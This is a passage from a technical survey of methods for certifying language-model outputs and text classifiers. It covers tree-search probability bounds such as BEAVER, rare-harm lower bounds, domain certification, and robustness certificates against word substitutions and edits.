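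The table uses an optional shortcut in which BEAVER rejects the prefix "bad" as soon as it appears, because nothing the decoder writes later can remove that word. Without the shortcut, "bad" would remain an unresolved leaf with probability 0.30, and the bounds after two expansions would be [0.35, 1]. The shortcut is not available for every requirement. For example, a program that does not compile yet may compile once the model has finished it.

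With a real vocabulary, each expansion would add tens of thousands of leaves, so BEAVER keeps only the most probable next tokens. It stops at 500 tokens, or earlier if the kept tokens already cover 99 percent of the probability. It adds the probability of the discarded tokens to the upper bound so that the bound remains valid.

### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem is that the true probability lies between the two bounds after every step. Every possible response is either a leaf of the tree or a continuation of exactly one unfinished leaf, so the leaves' probabilities always sum to 1. Expanding a leaf only divides its probability among its children. Testing a response either raises the lower bound or reduces the upper one, so the interval never gets wider and the user can stop at any time. The proof assumes that the decoder eventually stops, which a length limit ensures.

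The user chooses a tolerance ε, and BEAVER stops when no unresolved leaf has a probability above ε. The second theorem shows that no verifier that starts from an empty tree and expands one prefix per run of the model can reach this tolerance in fewer runs than one that expands the most probable leaf first. Any such verifier must expand every unfinished prefix with a probability above ε. Choosing the most probable leaf first expands only those prefixes, because a prefix is always at least as probable as its continuations.

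"Optimal" here refers only to reaching the tolerance, not to getting the narrowest interval for a given amount of computation. Suppose the two most probable leaves have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3. The first is the start of a long text, while the second is certain to end at the next token. BEAVER expands the first, although expanding the second would settle 0.3 of the probability almost immediately.

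Wadhwa and colleagues tried a rule that favours branches where the search has already found rejected responses. For one model on a coding task, the search reached a verdict on 178 of 300 prompts with this rule, compared with 157 with the standard rule, but it used about 30 percent more model runs.

### Results on five models

The evaluation in *BEAVER* covers five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. There are three tasks, each with 300 prompts that combine an ordinary request with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour:

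- In the privacy task, the model sees five names with email addresses and must supply the address for a sixth name. The test rejects any response that contains a real address from a set of 3,294 in the Enron email collection.
- In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ file that stops just before an insecure line, and a rule-based detector looks for insecure code.
- In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence, and an automatic classifier scores the result.

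Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable response is below 90 percent and safe otherwise. A prompt remains undecided if the interval contains the 90 percent threshold. The table combines the five models, so each row covers 1,500 cases.

| Task | Length limit | Mean runs of the model | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 16 tokens | 19 | 768 | 641 | 91 |
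| Code | 32 tokens | 1,139 | 592 | 214 | 694 |
| Toxicity | 32 tokens | 538 | 969 | 218 | 313 |

The intervals were narrow for privacy, with average widths of 0.004 to 0.043 depending on the model. They were wider for toxicity, averaging 0.215 to 0.390. On the code task, the average width for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, was about 0.25. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes for code or toxicity and a few seconds for privacy.

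The baseline verifier samples complete responses and adds the exact probability of each new one to the accepted or rejected total. Its bounds are therefore also sound, but repeated samples don't tighten them. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, and the baseline needed 4.4 times as many model runs. On code, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many. On privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but the baseline needed 13 times as many runs.

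The factor of 7.6 does not measure BEAVER's advantage over ordinary statistical testing, because the baseline's bounds must hold with certainty and ignore how often sampled responses are toxic. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, the baseline could rule out only about 5 percent of the probability on average after 2,166 runs. Those runs are enough to generate at least 67 responses. BEAVER's bounds put the average probability of a toxic response at 68 percent or more, so about 46 of the 67 would be toxic for a typical prompt. A standard 95 percent confidence interval would then put the probability above 50 percent, well over the 10 percent needed to call the prompt risky.

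Bounds that hold with certainty have an advantage over confidence intervals when there are many prompts. With 1,500 separate 95 percent intervals, up to 75 could be expected to miss the true probability, with no way to tell which. BEAVER's bounds have no such error rate, but they depend on the probabilities the software reports. Because of rounding differences on the server, two identical runs gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of 300 prompts.

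### Why long and varied texts leave wide gaps

More computing time would not have settled most of the undecided code prompts at the chosen tolerance. Only 126 of the 1,500 cases used up the limit of 2,500 runs. In most of the others, BEAVER had reached the tolerance of 0.001, but the many leaves with probabilities below it still added up to a large total.

For example, suppose a decoder chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 20 steps and then stops. After ten steps, every prefix has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, which is just below 0.001. BEAVER therefore stops after 1,023 expansions, without reaching any complete response. If no early check applies, its bounds are still [0, 1]. Settling every response would take 1,048,575 expansions.

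Now suppose the decoder gives one token a probability of 99 percent at every step. The most likely text then has a probability of 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent, and BEAVER can find it with 20 expansions. Both decoders write 20 tokens, but the first has much higher entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability over many more texts. If the entropy averages h bits per token, a typical text of T tokens has a probability of about 2^(−hT), so the number of expansions needed grows roughly as 2^(hT).

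Variety among harmless outputs can also prevent certification. In a separate experiment, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled written reasoning from two models and bounded the probability of a toxic final answer. One model's reasoning ended in a decision to refuse 301 times, but BEAVER could certify only one of those answers as safe. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance.

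A smaller tolerance narrows the interval slowly. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts per task.

| Tolerance | Code: average width | Code: runs | Toxicity: average width | Toxicity: runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

If the trend for code continued, reaching an average width of 0.01 would take tens of millions of runs per prompt. These responses have at most 32 tokens, while a chatbot's reply often has hundreds.

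Restricting the decoder helps much more. At a temperature of 0.7, with top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, the average width on the code task fell to 0.011, the average number of runs fell to 305, and only 9 of the 300 prompts remained undecided. These bounds apply only to a decoder with the same settings. Raising the temperature, for example, changes the output distribution and invalidates the certificate.

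The order of the search also affects the bound. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) builds a similar tree but applies a fixed cut-off at each step, such as keeping the most probable tokens that together reach 90 percent of the probability. It combines the remaining tokens into a single end state. For the Gemma model, three tokens are enough on average to reach 90 percent, so the tree stays manageable. But if each step keeps exactly 90 percent, the tree covers only 35 percent of the probability after 10 tokens and 3 percent after 32. A result of zero for biased text means only that the explored part contains none. To get a sound upper bound for the full model, the verifier has to add the probability of the end states.

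Tree search is most useful when a few texts account for most of the probability, for example when a model has memorised a passage from its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses a tree search to find lower bounds on the probability that a model reproduces such a passage. Memorised continuations use highly ranked tokens at almost every step, so the search rarely discards them. The paper offers no comparable guarantee for less probable continuations.

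### Rare harm and one-sided bounds

For a well-trained model and an ordinary prompt, the probability of a harmful response may be one in a million or less. An interval of width 0.2 gives little information at that scale, and sampling has trouble too. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, first apply the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If none of n samples is harmful, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

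1 − (α/2)^(1/n),

where α is the permitted chance of error. For α = 0.05 and large n, this is about 3.7/n. Showing that the probability is below one in a million would therefore take about 3.7 million harmless samples.

Nazeri and colleagues search a tree of prefixes for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a sound lower bound on the probability of a harmful response, however little of the tree the search has covered. To find harmful branches early, they average the model's internal activations over harmful example responses and over an equal number of harmless ones, then take the difference as a direction. The search prefers prefixes that are both probable and well aligned with this direction. A poor direction makes the search less effective but cannot make the bound false, because only responses that a separate test has labelled harmful count towards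 it.

With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, sampling found no harmful response in any reported setting. The tree search usually found some, with total probabilities ranging from less than 10⁻³³ to about 10⁻⁶. In one setting, the search gave a lower bound of 6 × 10⁻⁷, while sampling gave an upper bound of 4.9 percent. The search proved that a harmful response was possible, but the two bounds differ by a factor of about 80,000.

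Wadhwa and colleagues object that a lower bound on harm can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. They also built their own version of the method and tested it on 50 prompts for each of two models and two tasks. It certified no prompts as safe. On toxicity, it certified 6 prompts as risky for one model and 20 for the other, compared with 8 and 47 for BEAVER. On code, it certified 12 and 13 as risky, compared with 19 and 18 for BEAVER.

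The objection is correct, but the comparison uses a threshold of 10 percent, and Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events. At a threshold of one in a million, BEAVER could not certify safety either unless it resolved almost all of the probability. Finding harmful responses is also useful because developers can train the model not to produce them.

### Replacing each probability with an interval

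Both methods analyse one fixed prompt. BEAVER can also sample prompts from a large collection and estimate what share are risky. On the privacy task, at least 42 percent of prompts were risky for each of the five models, with 95 percent confidence. This estimate covers a distribution of separate prompts, not every point in a continuous region.

For a latent region, each branch of the tree has an interval of possible probabilities instead of a single value. The tree is then an interval Markov chain, which *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) defines as a set of states with a lower and an upper limit on every transition probability. An adversary can choose any values within these limits, provided the probabilities leaving each state add up to 1, and the bounds on the unwanted output's probability must hold for every such choice.

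Suppose each next-token probability in the three-token tree can rise or fall by 0.05 over the region. After the prefix "good", the probability of ending the response lies between 0.65 and 0.75, and the probability of "bad" between 0.05 and 0.15. The lower bound on the chance of an acceptable response from this point is 0.65, which assumes that every unresolved response is unacceptable. The upper bound is 0.95, which assumes that they are all acceptable.

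At the root, the adversary who wants the lowest result gives each token its lower limit, 0.45 for "good", 0.25 for "bad" and 0.15 for the end marker. This leaves 0.15 to distribute. "Bad" takes 0.10 of it, which brings it to its upper limit, and "good" takes the other 0.05. The lower bound is

0.50 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.475.

Distributing the remainder in the opposite order gives an upper bound of 0.725, so the interval widens from [0.55, 0.65] for a single input to [0.475, 0.725].

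Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 clearly tightens the bounds. Without this requirement, multiplying the limits along each path and adding the results gives [0.44, 0.80]. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (2021) uses the same requirement to tighten safety bounds for controllers when the limits on the transition probabilities are loose.

These bounds are sound because the real probabilities at any latent vector are among the adversary's choices. They are often pessimistic, since the adversary can combine the first-token probabilities of one latent vector with the second-token probabilities of another. Splitting the region into smaller pieces reduces this effect.

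The algorithm would need three changes. Each expansion would require bound propagation through the whole model instead of one ordinary run. The search would have to rank leaves by the highest probability they can have anywhere in the region, so it might expand prefixes that are likely at only a few latent vectors. When it discards unlikely tokens, it would need an upper bound on their total probability that holds across the whole region.

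As a shortcut, a verifier could build the tree at a reference point z₀ and then widen the resulting interval by e√T/2 on each side, where e bounds the change in every logit. This margin comes from applying the square-root bound for sampled text to the process that stops when it reaches a leaf, so e has to hold only on the prefixes that the search has expanded. For e = 0.01 and T = 32, the margin is 0.028, which would widen BEAVER's average interval for Qwen3-4B on toxicity from [0.68, 0.91] to about [0.65, 0.94].

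Proving such a small e is the hard part. The verifier would need to prove it at about 560 prefixes, in a transformer with four billion parameters and dozens of layers. The exact softmax bounds of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had been tried only on models with a single attention block. No published system appears to combine tree bounds, in either form, with bound propagation over a region.

### A bound for every prompt

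One published method covers all prompts, but it changes the decoder and bounds the probability of only one response at a time. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) aim to keep a chatbot on its intended subject even when a user tries to trick it. They train a second, smaller model, the guide, which learns only from texts about that subject and never receives the user's prompt.

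The main model proposes a response y of N tokens to the prompt x. The system accepts it only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

where L and G are the probabilities that the main model and the guide give to y, and k is a chosen constant. After R rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. In each attempt, the system can output y only if the main model proposes it, which happens with probability L(y | x), and the inequality holds. The probability of y is therefore at most R × 2^(kN) × G(y), whatever the prompt.

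This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so it avoids bound propagation. But a user usually cares about the probability of any unwanted response, and Emde and colleagues describe the sum of the limits over all unwanted responses as intractable. For responses of length N, that sum equals R × 2^(kN) times the probability that the guide writes an unwanted response of that length. A tree search could bound that probability, since the guide has no prompt to vary. With k = 1 and N = 32, 2^(kN) is about 4.3 billion, so the search would have to prove that the guide writes an unwanted response less than once in 4.3 billion attempts before the summed limit fell below 1.

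## How can a classifier be checked on every text a decoder can produce?

In the image pipeline, the decoder's numerical bounds go straight into the classifier. In a text pipeline, the classifier receives finished texts. For greedy decoding, or sampling with fixed noise, the bounds on the decoder give a list of token sequences that includes everything it can write from the latent region. The verifier must then prove that the classifier gives every text on the list the same label. (With fresh noise, every string is possible, so the classifier can only serve as the accept-or-reject test in a tree search such as *BEAVER*.)

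### Running the classifier on each text

If the list is short, the verifier can run the classifier on each text. Suppose a decoder takes an input z in [−1, 1] and writes "The", then "food" or "meal", then "was", then "good" or "great", and then the end marker. It chooses "food" when z is above −0.3. After "The food was", it chooses "good" when z is above 0.4, and after "The meal was", it chooses "good" when z is above −0.7. The last column shows the classifier's score for "positive" minus its score for "negative".

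| Range of z | Text | Lead of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.7 | The meal was great | 3.2 |
| −0.7 to −0.3 | The meal was good | 1.9 |
| −0.3 to 0.4 | The food was great | 3.4 |
| 0.4 to 1 | The food was good | 2.1 |

All four leads are positive, so every text from the region gets the label "positive". This step is exact and needs no bounds on the classifier, so the classifier can have any architecture and depth.

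The text changes three times in this region, so no stability certificate exists for it. Following a single prefix would certify only the word "The". The label claim is easier to prove here because the verifier doesn't have to rule out harmless alternatives. If loose bounds left "excellent" as a possible last word, the verifier would add two texts to the list, and the proof would still succeed if the classifier labelled both as positive. If the bounds left "bad" as a possibility, the proof would fail, and the verifier would need tighter bounds to rule out that word.

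Testing only the texts that seem most likely to fool the classifier can miss others that do fool it. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* compares such a search with an exhaustive check on sentences from film reviews, allowing up to three typos in each. One classifier, trained to resist attacks, kept the correct label on 74.9 percent of sentences when a gradient-guided attack chose the typos, but on 25.8 percent when the experimenters tried every combination. The exhaustive check needed up to 1,436,026 runs of the classifier for a single sentence.

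### A set of alternatives at each position

The verifier can describe a longer list more compactly by collecting the tokens that may appear at each position, then bound the classifier over every combination of them. The 2019 paper on symbol substitutions and *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for classifiers whose input may contain substituted words.

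Jia and colleagues allow an attacker to replace every word of a film review with one of up to eight similar words. They enclose the allowed word vectors at each position in the smallest possible box and propagate the boxes through the classifier by interval arithmetic. The median review has 10³¹ variants, but the amount of computation does not depend on that number.

The results depend heavily on training. With ordinary training, interval arithmetic certified 0.1 percent of 1,000 reviews for a convolutional network. When Jia and colleagues trained the network to keep its interval bounds tight, the share rose to 74.2 percent, although accuracy on unchanged reviews fell from 89 to 81 percent. An attack on this network found errors on 25.0 percent of the reviews, so no method could have certified more than 75.0 percent, and false alarms were therefore rare. Certifying all 1,000 reviews took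 5 seconds, while the attack took over 3 hours.

For a decoder, the sets of alternatives come from the decoding tree instead of a list of similar words. Every text the decoder can produce is one of the combinations, so a proof that covers all combinations is sound. However, a set may contain words with very different meanings, such as "food" and "service", which could make the boxes much larger than those in the experiments with similar words.

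The combinations also include texts that the decoder never writes. Suppose a decoder writes either "not bad" or "very good". The sets are {not, very} for the first word and {bad, good} for the second, which also allow "not good" and "very bad". A sensible classifier labels both as negative, so the proof fails even if the verifier computes the classifier's scores exactly.

In a small example that shows where the information is lost, −1 represents "not" and "bad", 1 represents "very" and "good", and the classifier's positive score is the product of the two words' numbers.

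| Text | Score | Can the decoder write it? |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 1 | yes |
| very good | 1 | yes |
| not good | −1 | no |
| very bad | −1 | no |

Interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1], which is exact for the four combinations but too wide to be useful for the two real texts, because the sets record which words can appear at each position but not which words appear together.

Longer texts make this worse. The toy decoder can write only (0, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 4), but two possible tokens at each of three positions allow eight texts. If the verifier also joins cases inside the decoder, the sets of possible tokens at the three positions grow to two, three and five, which allow 30 texts.

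One remedy is to divide the list into groups, for example by the first word that can vary, and give each group its own sets. In the two-word example, each group contains one real text and nothing else. Another remedy is to use the convex hull of whole texts instead of a separate box for each position. The hull of "not bad" and "very good" is a line segment from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), which contains neither of the mixed texts. The score is never negative on this segment but is 0 at its midpoint, so the hull alone is not enough to prove that the score is strictly positive.

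The paper on symbol substitutions uses such a hull when an attacker can change only a few symbols. For one change, the hull's corners are the original text x and each text p with a single substitution. For up to k changes, the method moves each changed corner k times as far from x, to x + k(p − x). The larger hull contains every text with k substitutions at different positions, because that text's vector is the average of k of the new corners. A separate box for each position would also include texts with every symbol changed.

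### Deeper classifiers

The 2019 experiments used only shallow classifiers. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried interval arithmetic on the transformer BERT and obtained no usable certificate. The paper attributes this to intervals that grow exponentially with depth.

More recent deterministic methods have also stayed with small architectures. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, cover LSTMs and convolutional networks. If coordinate j of the input changes by d_j, they limit the change in a score to

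(sum of M_j |d_j|) + ½ × (sum of T_jk |d_j| |d_k|),

where M_j limits the slope and T_jk the curvature. Training penalises both. On a set of Yahoo texts, the method reached a certified accuracy of 90.7 percent, about 23.4 percent better than a method that limits only the slope. But if M_j limits the slope over the whole input region, the first sum is already a sound bound, and adding the second can only loosen it. The improvement therefore presumably comes from training smoother models.

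Randomised smoothing avoids bounds on the network altogether. It runs the classifier on many random alterations of a text and returns the most common label. The proof in *CluCERT* (2025), which applies smoothing to large language models, shows why this resists word substitutions. Each run keeps s of the text's n words at random and builds an input from those words alone. If two texts differ at no more than d positions, the kept words avoid all the differences with probability at least

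C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. The classifier then receives the same input for both texts. The probability of any label can therefore differ between the texts by at most 1 minus this ratio.

For 20 words, two differences and two kept words, the limit is 0.195. With two possible labels, the result is safe if one label wins more than 69.5 percent of the time. Keeping five words gives the classifier more information but raises the required share to 94.7 percent.

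Randomized smoothing could complete the verification of a decoder followed by a classifier. If every text on the list of possible outputs differs from a reference text in at most d positions, one certificate of radius d at the reference covers them all. But the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. It also holds only with high confidence, because the verifier estimates the label probabilities by sampling.

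### When one extra word shifts the rest

Keeping a separate set of possible words for each position works poorly when the texts differ in length. Suppose a decoder can write either a 20-word text or the same text with an extra word after the first. The extra word moves every later word one place along. If neighbouring words differ and the verifier pads the shorter text with a blank, 20 positions have two alternatives each, so the sets allow 1,048,576 texts when the decoder can produce only two.

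*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) identifies fixed input length as a basic limitation of interval methods. Its alternative uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. For a convolutional classifier, the method computes a number G such that one edit changes the gap between two label scores by at most G. Dividing the gap by G and rounding down gives a safe number of edits. For example, a gap of 5 and a G of 2 allow two edits.

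This takes a single run of the classifier and works for texts of any length. On a collection of news articles, it certified the correct label for 38.80 percent of texts against one edit and 13.93 percent against two. Most decoded alternatives differ by more edits than that. Turning "good" into "great", for example, takes four. The certificate also covers every string within the distance, and most of those are misspellings that the decoder would never produce.

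*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) counts edits in tokens, so replacing "good" with "great" is one edit if each word is a single token. Its smoothing method deletes tokens at random, at a rate that depends on the text's length, because longer texts can usually lose a larger share of their tokens without changing the label. If it deletes the extra word from a longer text, the result can match one it produces from the shorter text, so deletion alone also certifies against insertions and replacements. Like other smoothing certificates, those from *AdaptDel* hold with high probability.

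### ARC and recurrent classifiers

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) presents ARC (Abstract Recursive Certification), a method designed for recurrent classifiers, which read one word at a time and update a hidden state. ARC gives a deterministic answer for texts of different lengths. The user writes rules for editing a text, such as "delete up to two minor words" or "replace up to two words with synonyms".

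ARC groups the possible hidden states by the number of words the classifier has read, the number of words of the original text those words account for, and the edits made so far. It builds each group from earlier groups, covering both the case where the last word read is an unedited word of the original and the case where it is the result of an edit. For each group, ARC stores one interval for every entry of the hidden state.

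Suppose an edit can delete either "to" or "the" from "to the movie". After one deletion, the classifier has read only one of the first two words, so it has two possible states. ARC joins them into one set of intervals and then reads "movie" once. It tracks the position in the original text separately from the position in the edited text, so a deletion doesn't change which words follow. For fixed limits on the number of edits, the number of recurrent steps grows only linearly with the length of the text.

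Joining the states loses some precision. In one test, the rules allowed up to k duplicated words and k synonyms. An exhaustive check was feasible only up to k = 3, and in that range the share of sentences ARC certified was on average 8.2 percentage points below the true share. ARC certified 63.7 percent of the test sentences for k = 1 and 41.7 percent for k = 5, where a sentence could have about 10¹⁰ variants. Certifying the whole test set took 3.6 minutes on average.

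Sharing prefixes and joining states could also work for a decoder's list of texts, with the decoding tree replacing the editing rules. Reading the four restaurant texts separately takes 16 word steps. Reading each shared prefix only once takes nine. Joining the states after "food" and "meal" reduces the count to six, because both words have the same possible continuations.

Joining states here adds no new texts and only loosens the bounds on the classifier's scores, whereas joining states inside the decoder can add candidate tokens. The verifier should still not join the states after "not" and "very" in the earlier example, because their continuations differ. The result is a word lattice, in which branches separate and meet again. The paper on symbol substitutions notes that speech recognition and translation systems already use lattices to store huge numbers of sentences compactly.

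### ARC-Tran and one-layer transformers

Most current classifiers are transformers, which pose two further problems for ARC. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) addresses both with a method called ARC-Tran.

The first problem is that a transformer adds a position vector to each token's embedding. In "to the", the input for "the" is its embedding plus the vector for position 2. If an edit deletes "to", the input for "the" becomes the same embedding plus the vector for position 1. ARC-Tran therefore stores the token and its position separately and adds them only after determining the token's new position.

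The second problem is that attention uses all earlier positions, not just one previous state. The verifier could store intervals for every position, but these don't record how many edits have been made. Suppose the text is "A B" and the rules allow one synonym substitution, so the variants are "a B" and "A b". Separate intervals for the two positions also allow "a b", which has two substitutions. The same loss of information turned "not bad" into "not good".

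ARC-Tran avoids it by computing attention as a running average. Let s_i be the attention score at position i and v_i the value there. Start with L₁ = s₁ and A₁ = v₁, and then for each later position compute

w_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(L_{i−1}) + exp(s_i)),

A_i = A_{i−1} + w_i (v_i − A_{i−1}),

L_i = log(exp(L_{i−1}) + exp(s_i)).

After the last position, A is exactly the softmax average. For example, suppose exp(s) is 1, 1 and 2 at three positions, and the values there are 4, 2 and 1. The running average goes from 4 to 3 to 2, and the direct calculation gives (4 + 2 + 2)/4 = 2. Each step needs only the previous A and L, so ARC can treat the pair like the hidden state of a recurrent network.

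The table compares both methods on film-review sentences with up to two duplicated words and two synonyms. "Exhaustive" is the share of sentences that keep the correct label when every variant is tested.

| Classifier and training | Accuracy | Certified | Exhaustive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 84.6% | 0.5% | 55.1% |
| LSTM, with ARC | 80.2% | 55.4% | 64.0% |
| Transformer, ordinary | 79.90% | 9.06% | 63.32% |
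| Transformer, with ARC-Tran | 79.19% | 64.80% | 72.71% |

With ordinary training, both classifiers are far more robust than the certificates show, so most failures to certify are false alarms. Training against the bounds removes most of these false alarms. Anyone who can choose which classifier to verify should therefore choose one trained this way, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

The transformer had a single layer with two attention heads and no layer normalisation, and the prototype handled only duplication and synonyms. The restriction to one layer is serious because, in a second layer, the value at each position is the result of attention over all the earlier positions, so a single running average no longer contains enough information. The recurrence is also slower on a GPU than ordinary attention because it runs one position at a time.

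### Different tokenizers

A decoder and a classifier often split text into tokens differently. When they do, the pipeline turns the decoder's tokens into a string and splits it again for the classifier. This is another discrete step that numerical bounds cannot pass through.

Suppose a decoder writes "hope" followed by either "ful" or "less", so the two versions have the same number of tokens and differ in only one. The classifier's tokenizer might encode "hopeful" as one token but split "hopeless" into "hope" and "less". The decoder's substitution then becomes an insertion in the classifier's input, which shifts every later token.

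Using the same vocabulary for both networks doesn't fully solve the problem. A decoder can still split a word in an unusual way, such as "tongue" and "less" for "tongueless". If the pipeline converts the decoder's tokens to a string, the classifier's tokenizer restores the standard split, so a verifier that passes the decoder's tokens straight to the classifier would check the wrong input.

For a short list of sequences, the verifier can convert each one to a string and run the classifier's own tokenizer on it, which is exact. For a lattice, it can treat each whole word as one branch and replace the word with the classifier's tokens. This is safe if the tokenizer never merges characters across a space and always splits a word the same way, whatever surrounds it. Otherwise, the verifier must keep more of the neighbouring text in each branch. Certificates that count token edits, such as those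 of Huang and colleagues, must count them after the classifier's tokenizer has run.

### When a label claim is no easier to prove

If a stability certificate exists, one run of the classifier is enough to check the label claim. If the text can change, the label claim may still be true, but proving it requires bounds on every branch the decoder might follow. In the restaurant example, the branches contain ten prefixes, including those before the end marker, compared with five for a single text of the same length. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of contested steps.

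The verifier also needs a length limit or a proof that the decoder stops, because a branch without an end marker has no finished text for the classifier to label. Wang and colleagues' integer program can provide such a proof.

A robust classifier can't make up for poor bounds on the decoder. If a step leaves the whole vocabulary possible, the candidates will almost certainly include words such as "not" or "terrible" that should change the label. Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which any symbol can appear at any position, so the box of embeddings contains every text of that length and verification is impossible. A classifier that gave all those texts the same label would be useless. The decoder's bounds therefore have to exclude every text that should get a different label, but they can include any number of other texts.

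### What the region leaves out

A successful proof covers only the texts that this decoder produces from this latent region. It would not show that the classifier labels every favourable restaurant review correctly. For example, the decoder may produce "Dinner was lovely" only from a latent vector outside the region, or may never produce it.

Casadio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must admit to being a machine when a user asks. People can ask this in almost unlimited ways. When the verifier checks regions around the embeddings of known questions, smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer of the questions in a test set. Regions built around several rewordings of a question were easier to verify and contained more test questions than plain balls around one embedding.

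Starting from a decoder guarantees that the region represents real texts, but not that those texts share a meaning. In one of Casadio and colleagues' examples, a language model reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a decoder produced both sentences from one region, a verifier could correctly prove that the classifier treats both as questions about the chatbot's identity, even though that classification is wrong for the second sentence.
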